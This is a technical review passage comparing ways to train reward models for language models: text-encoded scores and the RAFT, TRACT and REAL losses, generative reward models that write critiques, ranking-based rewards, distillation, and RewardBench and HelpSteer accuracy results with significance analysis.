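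The gain also appears when models rate responses. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 100,000 responses that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 5. Without explanations before the score, cross-entropy training with ordinary decoding gave an average correlation of 0.488 with the reference scores on four test sets, and RAFT gave 0.623. The gap was small on the test set built like the training data (0.890 against 0.932) and large on the other three, such as MT Bench, where the correlation rose from 0.279 to 0.483. RAFT changes both the loss and the readout, so this comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

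RAFT averages the possible digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, and then squares the error of that average. Averaging the squared error of each digit instead gives a loss equal to RAFT's plus the variance of the model's distribution. The extra term penalises any spread, so the model learns to put all its probability on one value and can no longer express a 2.6 as a mixture of 2 and 3. In Lukasik and colleagues' test on sentence similarity, the alternative loss gave an error of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for RAFT.

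RAFT has the opposite weakness, because its loss does not control the shape of the distribution. If the label is 2, a model that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 4 has zero loss, but greedy decoding would write 0 or 4. Lukasik and colleagues found that the digit probabilities did spread out after training. A model trained with RAFT therefore needs the mean readout, and its probabilities no longer have to match how often annotators give each rating. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add the cross-entropy of the correct digit to the loss, with an adjustable weight, which penalises such splits. They also prove that the mean rating given the input, which minimises squared error, also maximises the correlation with the ratings.

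### Numbers with more than one digit

A whole-number rating from 0 to 9 fits into one token. An average rating such as 2.67 usually needs several, and so does a 10 if the tokeniser splits numbers into digits. In that case, on a scale from 1 to 10, the probability of "1" as the first token covers both the lowest rating and the highest, and a readout that uses only the first token would confuse them.

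*Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) studthe how well a model can learn to predict numbers written digit by digit. They replaced the usual regression head with a very small transformer that takes a feature vector and generates digits, and trained it with plain cross-entropy. They split numbers into tokens in two ways. The normalised scheme rescales every value to between 0 and 1 and writes its first few digits, so 0.734 becomes 7, 3, 4. The unnormalised scheme works like scientific notation, with tokens for the sign, the exponent and the leading digits, and can cover almost any range.

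Each digit of a score narrows the interval that contains it. In binary, the first token selects the lower or upper half of the range, the second selects half of that, and so on. A sequence of k tokens therefore identifies one of 2^k equal bins, and the bin's probability is the product of the token probabilities. The model can represent a distribution of almost any shape, including one with separate peaks at 0 and 4, and the trainer doesn't have to specify the shape in advance. Three decimal digits distinguish 1,000 values with a vocabulary of ten digit tokens, whereas a classification head would need 1,000 outputs.

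Finer bins need more data. If f is the true density of the values and N is the number of samples, Song and Bahri show that the expected squared error of the estimated density is approximately

(4^−k / 12) × ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2^k / N

The first term in the error formula comes from treating the density as flat within each bin, and each extra bit divides it by four. The second comes from having few samples per bin, and each extra bit doubles it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best number of bits rises by one each time the data grow about eightfold. In Song and Bahri's experiment with 16,384 samples from a bell-shaped distribution, the best setting was about five bits, or 32 bins. With only 1,024 samples and more than nine bits, the digit model had lower error than the formula predicts, while a histogram with one output per bin matched the formula closely. Song and Bahri suggest that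 the network is biased toward smooth distributions and so fits less of the noise.

Learning what digits mean from scratch took less data than one might expect. On real tabular datasets with up to 10,000 training rows, the digit model ranked examples better than an ordinary regression head in most tasks. Even with about ten rows, it sometimes had the lower error because the regression head was numerically unstable. Both used the same feature network, and the part that generates digits made up less than 10% of the weights.

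In the unnormalised scheme, one wrong exponent token can turn a 3 into a number in the thousands or millions, and a few such samples ruin the mean. Song and Bahri reduced the damage by training the model to write each number several times and taking a majority vote at every position, though too many repetitions made the task harder to learn. Ratings on a fixed scale avoid the problem.

These results come from numerical data, with one target per example and a separate token for every digit. Song and Bahri propose writing several targets one after another, as SteerLM does, but do not test this. They expect real language models to do somewhat worse, because many have tokens that combine digits and ordinary sampling can pick an invalid token.

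Another option is to add a token for every decimal value, but cross-entropy training then has few examples of each one. Lukasik and colleagues tried this in the RAFT study with steps of 0.05 between 0 and 5, and 17 of the 101 new tokens never appeared in the training data. RAFT does not need the extra tokens, since a weighted average of the existing digits can equal any value between them. RAFT's error stayed between 0.61 and 0.66 for every step size from 0.05 to 1.

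### Reusing what the model already knows

A regression head starts from random weights, while a text-encoded target uses the output layer that the language model learned in pretraining. Lukasik and colleagues tested how much this matters by also training from a backbone with random weights. On the wireless reviews, the pretrained 2-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.47 with RAFT and 0.51 with a regression head. RAFT also started from a much lower error and needed fewer training steps. When the backbone had random weights, RAFT did worse than the head, with an error of 1.85 compared with 0.94.

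The model probably does not rely on its knowledge of numbers. When Lukasik and colleagues reversed the digits, so that the token "5" stood for one star and "1" for five, the error rose only from 0.47 to 0.48. The letters a to e worked equally well. The month names January to May raised the error to 0.83 for this model but made little difference for the 9-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning can evidently attach new values to most familiar tokens, so the benefit seems to come from starting with trained output weights of some kind.

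Adding an attribute is also mechanically simple. A text model needs only a new name in the string and some examples labelled with it, whereas a head needs a new row of weights. Datasets that rate different attributes can share one format. Each essay in Do and colleagues' data had scores for five to seven of eleven possible traits, and the model learned to write "nan" (not a number) for the rest, without a separate layer for any trait. Voice, the trait with the fewest examples (723 essays), still had the lowest agreement with human markers, at 0.570, so a shared output format does not remove the need for labels.

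### Broken strings, format and speed

A head always returns numbers, but a generated string may omit an attribute, repeat one or contain a score that is off the scale, so the software that reads it needs a rule for invalid output. *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) accepts an output only if every trait appears in a fixed order, every score is within its range and every trait that doesn't apply is marked as such. The RAFT study by Lukasik and colleagues converts unreadable output to 0 by default. On HelpSteer2's scale, 0 is also the score for a useless response, so a formatting error could be mistaken for a real rating. Restricting generation to valid tokens prevents this.

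The mean readout has a less noticeable version of the same problem. If 10% of the probability goes to tokens that aren't numbers, a score of 3 shrinks to 2.7. Dividing by the total probability of the digits corrects this. The correction made no difference in the RAFT experiments, because the model had already learned to compensate for any missing probability during training.

The wording and layout of the prompt can also change the scores. Xu and colleagues asked six open-weight models to pick a score from a list of descriptions and varied the order of the list. An unbiased model would have chosen each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time. Changing the order alone gave a different winner among the candidate responses on 15% to 41% of prompts, which would affect best-of-n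 selection. For the judges that benefited from averaging over random orders, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores also shift when the labels for the score levels change, for example from digits to letters. These were general-purpose judges working from instructions. A reward model trained on one fixed template will probably vary less, as long as the template stays the same in use.

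Scoring also takes longer. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026), a study of regression with language models, rates the computation needed to run heads as low and that for RAIL and RAFT as high, since those methods may need several samples or a separate calculation for each candidate value. A single one-digit rating needs neither, though, because one set of next-token probabilities covers every digit. Five attributes take longer because the model has to choose each digit before it predicts the next. Even if software fills in the names and commas, that takes five sequential steps, compared with one for a head. The later steps are short, since the model can store its work on the prompt and response.

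Finding the exact mean takes much more computation for the later attributes. The model's expected score for verbosity depends on the four scores before it, which have 625 possible combinations at five values each. A trainer can average over a few sampled strings instead, or use only the most likely earlier digits, though any errors in those digits will affect the later scores. Asking for each attribute separately is also possible, but it loses any information the earlier scores would have provided.

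## Writing an explanation before the score

A language model that writes its scores as text can also write an explanation first. A generative reward model reads the prompt and one or more responses, writes a critique, then either scores each response or names the better one. If x is the prompt and response, z the critique and s the score, the probability of the whole output is

P(z, s | x) = P(z | x) × P(s | x, z)

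The score therefore depends on the text of the critique. A head has to compute its score in a single pass, while a generative reward model can work through a calculation line by line and use the result when it predicts the score. A mistake in the critique can also carry over into the score.

The generative models that Wang and colleagues trained for HelpSteer3-Preference analyse each response and then give it a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. If there are two responses, the models add a ranking score from 1 (the first is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). A and B both have a helpfulness rating of 3 on the older 0-to-4 scale, which corresponds to 4 on this one, and annotators slightly preferred B. The correct output therefore ends by recording both the tie, with helpfulness scores of 4 and 4, and the preference, with a ranking score of 4 (the second is slightly better).

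### Scoring one response or comparing two

A pointwise model gives each response its own score, which a trainer can use directly as the reward. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a pointwise model that can take any number of responses together and scores each from 1 to 10.

A pairwise model only predicts which of two responses is better. To get a reward for a new response, the trainer usually has the model compare it with a reference response from the same policy, then uses the probability of the token that marks the new response as the winner. For best-of-n selection, the trainer can run a tournament among the candidates.

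Both kinds of model can write a different critique each time, so a trainer can sample several and combine the results. A head that scores without a critique returns the same score every time. DeepSeek-GRM adds up a response's scores across samples. With eight samples, the total can take 73 values instead of 10, which makes ties less likely. A second reward model estimates which critiques are sound, and its estimates guide how the scores are combined.

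### Imitating written critiques

The simplest way to train a generative reward model is to apply the ordinary language-model loss to both the critique and the score in each example. In the TRACT study, Chiang and colleagues did this with critiques written by GPT-4. Scores from their 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had an average correlation of 0.557 with the reference scores, compared with 0.488 when they trained it to write only the score.

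The drawback is that the trained model has to rely on its own critiques, which differ from GPT-4's. On the training examples, its typical error was 0.12 points with GPT-4's critique and 0.63 with its own, probably because it had learned to infer the score from GPT-4's wording.

Liu and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-GRM on its own successful critiques. They sampled several critiques per prompt, kept those whose scores picked the right response, and dropped prompts that the model always got right. They also sampled critiques after telling the model which response was best. Some of these critiques left out much of the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks.

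TRACT deals with the mismatch in two stages. Chiang and colleagues first trained a model on GPT-4's critiques, then had it write new critiques for all the training examples. They paired these critiques with the original scores instead of the model's own, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the result. The new model's error was 0.45 whether it read the training critiques or its own.

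Both stages use the same loss:

L = λ (Σ_k k × p(k | x, z) − s)² − log P(z, s | x)

The first term is RAFT's squared error, except that the score probabilities depend on the critique. The second is the language-model loss on the critique and score. When Chiang and colleagues applied the two losses one after the other instead of together, the model often wrote very long critiques and never reached the score.

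| Training loss | Source of critiques | Readout | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4 | written score | 0.557 |
| Cross-entropy | the model itself | written score | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | the model itself | mean | 0.617 |
| RAFT | none | mean | 0.623 |
| TRACT, first stage only | GPT-4 | mean | 0.556 |
| TRACT, both stages | the model itself | mean | 0.650 |

The critiques account for little of TRACT's advantage. RAFT reaches a correlation of 0.623 without critiques, and TRACT's first stage alone scores lower. With cross-entropy training on the model's own critiques, switching to the mean readout adds 0.096. The full TRACT method's largest gain over RAFT is on MT Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, where the correlation rises from 0.483 to 0.555.

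### Rewarding a correct verdict

Reinforcement learning doesn't need written critiques to copy. The reward model writes several critiques for the same input, software checks each final answer against the label, and training makes the critiques that led to correct answers more probable. DeepSeek-GRM's rule is

- +1 if the best response gets the highest score, with no tie
- +1 if there is only one response and its score equals the label
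- −1 otherwise

If B is the better response, scores of 7 for A and 8 for B earn +1, and so do scores of 2 and 9. A tie at 8 earns −1. With two responses, the rule rewards only the right order and does not limit the size of the gap, much like the Bradley-Terry loss.

HelpSteer3-Preference uses the size of the error instead:

reward = −100 × (1 if the format is wrong) − |error in A's helpfulness| − |error in B's helpfulness| − |error in the ranking|

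For A and B, an output with the right helpfulness scores receives −1 if its ranking is 3 ("A is slightly better") and −2 if its ranking is 6 ("B is much better"). The rule therefore penalises exaggerating a correct preference more than slightly preferring the wrong response.

This training failed when Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model. The trained model scored 72.5% on RM-Bench and 53.4% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and where guessing gives 50%. The scores rose to 82.7% and 75.1% when they started instead from a 49-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had derived from the same Llama model and trained to reason before answering. RM-Bench accuracy rose from 70.8% to 91.4% on mathematics but hardly changed on safety. The starting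 model may have mattered so much because reinforcement learning can only strengthen useful critiques that the model already writes some of the time.

The paper also trained Bradley-Terry models on the same data, starting from the 70-billion-parameter instruction model.

| Training data | RM-Bench, Bradley-Terry | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, Bradley-Terry | JudgeBench, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
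| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 78.5% | 82.7% | 68.9% | 75.1% |
| English parts | 79.9% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| Multilingual part | 82.4% | 84.2% | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 72.0% |

Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised the best generative results to 85.5% and 78.6%. The generative model's advantage varied by subject. With the multilingual data, it gained 9.5 points on RM-Bench's mathematics questions and 7.9 on code, but lost 9.0 on chat. Some of the gain may come from the starting model's skill at mathematics rather than from the critiques.

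### Rewarding a good score distribution

A reward based on the written score can't distinguish between critiques that lead to the same number. Suppose the correct score is 5. After one critique, the model gives 5 a probability of 0.9 and 4 a probability of 0.1. After another, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the model writes 5 both times, both critiques get the same reward, even though the first led to a better prediction.

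REAL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, computes the reward from the score probabilities instead:

r = −(ŝ − s)² + λ log p(s | x, z)

Here ŝ is the mean of the score distribution after critique z. With λ = 1, the first critique gets −0.01 − 0.11 = −0.12 and the second gets −0.04 − 0.22 = −0.26. The training objective is the average of r over critiques that the model writes itself. Because r depends on the model's weights, the gradient has two parts:

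gradient = average of [ r × ∇ log P(z | x) + ∇r ]

The first part makes critiques that lead to accurate scores more probable. The second adjusts the score probabilities directly while holding the critique fixed. TRACT's training includes a counterpart to only the second part, so it trains the model to imitate every critique in its training data with equal weight.

REAL raised Mistral's average correlation to 0.679, compared with 0.641 for reinforcement learning with a reward for exact matches and 0.632 for TRACT. The TRACT score comes from Zhang and colleagues' own run and is slightly below the published figure. REAL did slightly worse than TRACT on the test set built like the training data (0.932 against 0.939), but beat it by 0.05 to 0.07 on the other three. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, REAL reached 0.710, compared with 0.626 for RAFT.

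Most of the gain seems to come from using the whole distribution to choose between critiques. Removing the second part of the gradient lowered the correlation only from 0.679 to 0.673, while a squared-error reward based on the written score reached 0.634. Averaging over ten critiques raised the correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681. Voting helped the HelpSteer3-Preference models more, perhaps because averaging whole-number scores recovers some of the detail that REAL's mean readout already provides.

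### What happens to the attributes

In a generative reward model, the attributes can be criteria in the prompt. The HelpSteer3-Preference prompt lists correctness, coherence, instruction-following, relevance and level of detail, but calls for only one helpfulness score per response. The model weighs the criteria as it writes, and the trainer can't see how much weight each one gets. To change the weighting, the trainer has to rewrite the prompt, with no guarantee that the model will respond as intended. With a vector target, the trainer can change a number in a formula instead.

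The model can also choose the criteria itself. DeepSeek-GRM first writes a set of principles for judging the responses, then applies them in its critique. ArmoRM's gate similarly sets attribute weights for each prompt, but DeepSeek-GRM's principles are readable text and don't have to come from a fixed list.

Liu and colleagues tested how the choice of principles affects accuracy on the trick questions in RewardBench. Gemma-2-27B was 59.1% accurate without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with a filtered set written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o was 76.1% accurate without principles, 75.9% with its own, and 77.8% with the filtered set. The filter kept only principles that had led to correct scores, so it relied on knowing the answers and would not work on new prompts. The results still suggest that better principles can improve scoring, and DeepSeek-GRM's training tries to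 produce them by basing rewards on the final scores.

A third option is to ask for a separate score and explanation for each attribute. This keeps the vector of scores and the trainer's control over the weights, but it requires more text.

### Checking the critique as well as the verdict

Rewarding only the verdict also reinforces flawed critiques when the verdict is correct. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues found that flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They counted a critique as flawed if its main points did not match a human annotator's, so some of these critiques may have raised valid points that the annotator left out.

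Their remedy is to reward agreement with the human critique:

- −1 if the format is invalid
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique does not match
- 1 + λ if both the verdict and the critique match

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, extracts the main arguments from both critiques and measures their overlap. On 49 examples labelled by hand, this method was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for asking GPT-5-mini directly whether a critique was correct.

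Few datasets include human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the critique reward for examples without a human critique. They kept updating it as the reward model's critiques changed. Rewarding critiques only where a human one existed gave worse results than ignoring critiques. They attribute this to inconsistent rewards between examples with and without human critiques.

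For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 63.4% with the critique reward and 61.6% without it. The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match its seven individual scores. The effect on policies was larger. A policy trained with the new reward model won 52.3% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only model and lost 39.4%, and its responses were shorter.

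The score may not depend on the critique, even when the critique is sound. The reward is computed from separate checks on the critique and the verdict, so a model could write a convincing critique and still base its verdict on something else.

### The cost of critiques and the problem of ties

Wang and colleagues estimate that their generative models need more than 100 times as much computation per judgement as a Bradley-Terry model, because the generative models may produce hundreds of tokens. Voting with 32 critiques multiplies that computation by 32. Training the generative model on all of HelpSteer3-Preference took 3,264 hours on an eight-GPU machine, compared with 30 hours for the Bradley-Terry model. Wang and colleagues consider the generative models much less practical for reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to score every response.

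Writing a critique first takes extra computation but can still produce a coarse reward. After a pairwise model writes its critique, the probability it assigns to a response beating the reference is often close to 0 or 1. If three of four responses beat the reference, the four rewards are roughly 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of about 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, so training reinforces the best and third-best responses about equally.

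In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use ranking-based reward construction to separate them. In one version, the reward model compares the sampled responses with one another, and each response's reward is the number of comparisons it wins. If the verdicts are consistent, the four responses get rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and GRPO gives them advantages of 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. If the verdicts form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts, giving repeated verdicts more weight.

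In the other version, the reward model compares each response with a fixed set of anchor responses from a reference policy. Wang and colleagues say this method takes less computation, but that depends on the number of anchors. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 judgements, while comparing each response with eight anchors takes 128. Another advantage of anchors is that the standard of comparison stays fixed as the policy improves.

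On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat, a policy trained with verdict probabilities won 35.8% of comparisons. Counting wins among the responses raised this to 38.7%, and using anchors raised it to 39.4%. With anchors and eight votes per comparison, it reached 41.3%. A conventional reward model trained on the same preferences gave 33.2%.

A win count shows only the order of the responses. If the verdicts are consistent, four nearly identical answers get the same win counts (3, 2, 1 and 0) as four very different ones. Wang and colleagues argue that differences in win counts reflect differences in quality, but this holds only if the other responses, or the anchors, are spread fairly evenly across the range of quality.

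### Keeping the benefit without the text

Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, tried to avoid the cost by using critiques only during training. Their reward model judges images generated from text prompts. It gives separate scores for how well the image matches the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. A 27-billion-parameter teacher reasons in text before predicting a distribution over scores. A 9-billion-parameter student then learns to predict the same distribution immediately, with the loss

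L = KL( teacher's distribution after its reasoning ‖ student's distribution without reasoning )

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the teacher puts all its probability on a score of 4 after half of its critiques of an image, and on a score of 3 after the other half. The student's expected loss is lowest when it gives each score a probability of 0.5, which makes its mean 3.5. In principle, the student's single prediction can therefore match the average over many of the teacher's critiques.

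| Model | Agreement with human preferences | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher, with reasoning | 89.6% | not given |
| 9B, trained directly on scores | 74.6% | 1 |
| 9B, trained to reason for itself | 84.0% | about 750 |
| 9B, trained to reason with the teacher's guidance | 83.1% | about 750 |
| 9B student, without reasoning | 88.6% | 1 |

On Jin and colleagues' own annotated test set, the student came within a point of the teacher and beat models of its own size that reasoned at length. The researchers also used the student's scores to train an image generator. On 400 prompts, human judges preferred the trained generator's images 41.3 percentage points more often than they preferred the original generator's.

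The method may not work as well for text. A model can often detect a six-fingered hand in one pass, but checking a long proof may require intermediate steps that a single prediction can't include. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the largest gains from generative reward models came in mathematics and code, where such steps matter most. The student also gives no explanation, so a developer who wants to know why a response got a low score would have to run the teacher on it.

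## Accuracy and generalisation compared

A comparison of targets is fair only if the models learn from the same prompts and responses. Few comparisons do this, because ratings and preferences usually come from different datasets. In the HelpSteer2-Preference study of October 2024, Wang and colleagues came close by training every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on HelpSteer2 responses and changing only the labels and the loss. However, the preference models had about a third fewer pairs, because filtering had removed those without a clear winner.

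The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent. The trick questions are the category that RewardBench calls Chat-Hard.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Trick questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Preferences, regular loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
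| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled loss | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with weight extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Written verdict only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Written justification, then verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| No training, prompted as a judge | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |

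The best regression model and the best preference model trained from scratch are 0.3 points apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in them, which for preferences includes their strength. The 93.7% model learned from both sets of labels, first the helpfulness ratings and then the preferences. Weight extrapolation continues along the line between the weights before and after the preference training:

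w = w_before + 1.52 × (w_after − w_before)

Wang and colleagues tried nearly thirty values before settling on 1.52.

The models that read both responses and generated a judgement in the annotators' style did worse than all the heads. Adding the annotators' reasons to the training text lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 88.1%. Using one justification per pair instead of up to three lowered it further, to 86.1%, with most of the loss on the trick questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that judging a pair is harder because the model has to work out a score for each response implicitly and then compare them.

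This result is weak evidence about text-encoded attribute scores, since none of these models wrote any. The deficit could come from generating text or from judging pairs, since the heads scored one response at a time. Judges that write text can also exceed 90%. On the October 2024 leaderboard, TextEval-Llama3.1-70B reached 93.5% and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B reached 93.3%, both by generating a verdict, though they were trained on different data.

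### Which gaps are larger than chance

RewardBench has 2,985 items. If they all counted equally, a model with 93% accuracy would have a standard error of √(0.93 × 0.07 / 2985), or 0.47 percentage points. But the overall score is the plain average of the four categories, so an item in a small category counts for more. With p_c for the accuracy in category c and n_c for its number of items,

standard error = ¼ × √( Σ_c p_c (1 − p_c) / n_c )

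This gives 0.54 points for the helpfulness-only model. The trick questions account for about 60% of the variance, although there are only 456 of them.

The gap between two models' scores has its own sampling error. If their mistakes were unrelated, two models at this level of accuracy would have to differ by about 1.5 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Models tested on the same items tend to fail on the same ones, which lowers the threshold. If one model is right and the other wrong on 5% of the items in each category, a gap of about 0.9 points is enough.

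By that standard, the differences between helpfulness-only regression and either the scaled preference loss (0.3 points) or five-attribute regression (0.6) are too small to rank the methods. The gains from adding preference training after regression (0.7) and from extrapolation (0.4) are also too small to interpret. The scaled loss's 1.2-point advantage over the regular loss is doubtful. The verdict-only model's 3.0-point deficit against the best regression model is larger than chance would explain, as is the 2.6-point difference between the regular loss and the full recipe, which reaches 94.1%. These thresholds leave out the further variation from training the same model again with a different random seed.

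Models with similar total scores can still differ on individual categories. The model trained with the regular preference loss scores 4.1 points lower on safety and 2.1 points higher on reasoning than the one trained with helpfulness-only regression, and each gap is about three standard errors.

### Test labels written by GPT-4

The best Nvidia model scored 94.1% overall, against 93.8% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a preference model, but it did worse on the trick questions, with 85.7% against 91.4%. Wang and colleagues traced this gap to the labels. Humans labelled three of the six sets of trick questions, and GPT-4 labelled the other three. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the human-labelled sets, but the Nvidia model was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on the sets labelled by GPT-4.

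Skywork's model got 26 more trick questions right than Nvidia's, and 23 of those had labels from GPT-4. If the category contained only the human-labelled items, the Nvidia model's overall lead would grow from 0.3 points to about 1.5. Skywork's training data included a dataset that GPT-4 had judged, so its model may have learned GPT-4's preferences as well as how to judge responses better. A reward model trained on AI labels can therefore look more accurate on this benchmark than one trained on human labels, whichever type of target it uses.

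GPT-4's labels may still be correct. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* includes a check of 50 RewardBench items, chosen from those its ten best models most often got wrong. Three doctoral students in language processing judged each item, and their majority agreed with the benchmark on 98% of them. If the GPT-4 labels are equally accurate, Skywork's advantage on them is real, and the extra data improved its model.

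### The same data on forty smaller backbones

*A Systematic Analysis* also repeats Nvidia's comparison on 40 instruction-tuned models of up to 10.3 billion parameters, training each once by regression on the five HelpSteer2 ratings and once on the HelpSteer2-Preference pairs. The regression version did better for 37 of the 40. The mean RewardBench score was 75.6% for the regression models and 62.6% for the preference models. This 13-point gap is more than eight times as large as any between the two methods at 70 billion parameters.

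The paper explains the gap by arguing that regression depends less on a strong backbone, so the gap should close as models improve. Its figures do not support this well. It cites Gemma-2-9B as one of two strong models with a small gap, but that model scored 88.1% with regression and 72.3% with preferences, a wider gap than average. The gap was 28 points for Falcon3-10B, the largest model in the study.

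A more likely explanation is that the preference runs were too short. With 6,766 pairs, 64 pairs per update and a single pass, each preference model got about 106 weight updates, and the first 20 were a warm-up. Each regression model made two passes over about 20,000 responses, or more than 600 updates. Many of the preference models had barely learned the easiest category. Falcon3-7B got 50.6% of the ordinary chat items right after preference training, about what guessing would give, and 96.6% after regression. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model reached 97.5% on those items with the same loss and the same preference data. The regression results also depended partly on the preference labels, because the researchers used the preference validation set to tune the weights that combine the five scores.

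Ratings were still much easier to learn from than preferences under ordinary settings, and this applies to developers with a small backbone and about 10,000 labelled pairs. It is unclear whether training longer on preferences would close the gap, particularly since Nvidia found that further passes over the preference data caused overfitting.

The backbone affected scores at least as much as the target did. Among models with six billion parameters or more, regression scores ranged from 72.2% to 88.1%. The backbone's earlier training also mattered. Reward models scored 72.9% when built on the raw Llama-3.1-8B and 84.2% when built on a version fine-tuned on instructions. Those built on versions of the fine-tuned model after preference tuning and reinforcement learning scored 81.6% and 80.2%, respectively. Nvidia's five-attribute model also varied with its backbone, scoring 88.8% when built on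 Llama-3-70B and 92.4% when built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

### Heads against text readouts

The only direct evidence on attribute scores written as text is one sentence in the 2023 HelpSteer paper, where Wang and colleagues say that a regression head worked better than SteerLM's text predictor. They give no scores for either version and name no test. Their predictor also had a different backbone from SteerLM's (13 billion parameters instead of 43 billion) and nine attributes instead of seven. The paper predates both the mean readout and RAFT, which trains on the squared error of that mean, so a text predictor that used them might have done better.

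The RELISH study is far more detailed, but it is not about reward models. Su and Lease compared heads with text readouts on six datasets: two on sentence similarity, three on machine translation quality, and one on the quality of AI-written statistical code. The table averages the results over four backbones of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Error is root mean squared error as a percentage of the rating scale.

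| Method | Backbone | Correlation with the labels | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, written score | untrained | 0.550 | 25.1 |
| Prompting, mean of 16 samples | untrained | 0.560 | 25.5 |
| Linear head | frozen | 0.444 | 23.1 |
| Two-layer head | frozen | 0.563 | 17.8 |
| Cross-entropy, written score | fine-tuned | 0.572 | 18.9 |
| Cross-entropy, mean of 16 samples | fine-tuned | 0.618 | 17.9 |
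| RAFT | fine-tuned | 0.661 | 15.7 |
| RELISH head | frozen | 0.729 | 12.6 |

The highest and lowest correlations both come from heads. The linear head averages the hidden states of all tokens and multiplies the result by one set of weights. The RELISH head starts from a learned vector of 256 numbers and updates it three times, each time drawing on the most relevant tokens. It has about 3.5 million weights and adds about 1% to the running time of a simple head. How a head gathers information evidently matters more here than whether the output is a number or text.

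The linear head's poor results do not carry over to reward models, which usually apply the head to the last token and train the whole backbone. Su and Lease also fitted the linear head to fine-tuned backbones, where it reached 0.449. Because those backbones were fine-tuned with the text loss, their features had not adapted to the head. When Lukasik and colleagues trained heads and backbones together in the RAFT study, the head came within a few hundredths of RAFT.

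The ranking also depends on the amount of data. RAFT did best with fewer than 256 labelled examples and the RELISH head with more than 512. HelpSteer2 has far more than 512 examples, which favours a head if the pattern holds for reward modelling. Su and Lease mention reward modelling only as a possible extension, because its labels usually come from pairwise comparisons.

### One backbone with both kinds of head

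Nvidia combined ratings and preferences by training on one after the other. SMORM, which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, trains on both at once. One backbone produces the hidden state h, a preference head w_S turns it into a single score, and attribute heads w_k turn it into ratings. The loss adds the two usual terms:

L = −log σ(w_S·(h_preferred − h_rejected)) + Σ_k (w_k·h − s_k)²

The preference pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets. After training, the developer can use the preference head alone, the average of the attribute heads, or the average of those two scores.

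Zhang and colleagues prove a link between the heads. Let r_S be the preference score and r̄ the average attribute score. Then for every response

r̄ ≥ c × r_S − ε

The theorem assumes that the hidden states are bounded and vary in every direction, and that the attribute ratings, taken together, do not correlate negatively with the preference score. The proof finds the best weights for each head and splits the attribute weights into a part along w_S and a remainder. The first part gives c, and ε is an upper bound on the remainder's contribution.

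The bound does not guarantee that a response with a higher preference score also has a higher average attribute score. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, a response with a preference score of 4 has an average attribute score of at least 1, and a response with a score of 2 has one of at least 0. The actual averages could be 1.2 and 2.5, which would reverse the order. The theorem does not guarantee that ε is small. The proof treats the hidden states as given, so the same bound would apply to two heads fitted separately to a frozen backbone. It also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error, which may give a different direction for w_S on real data.

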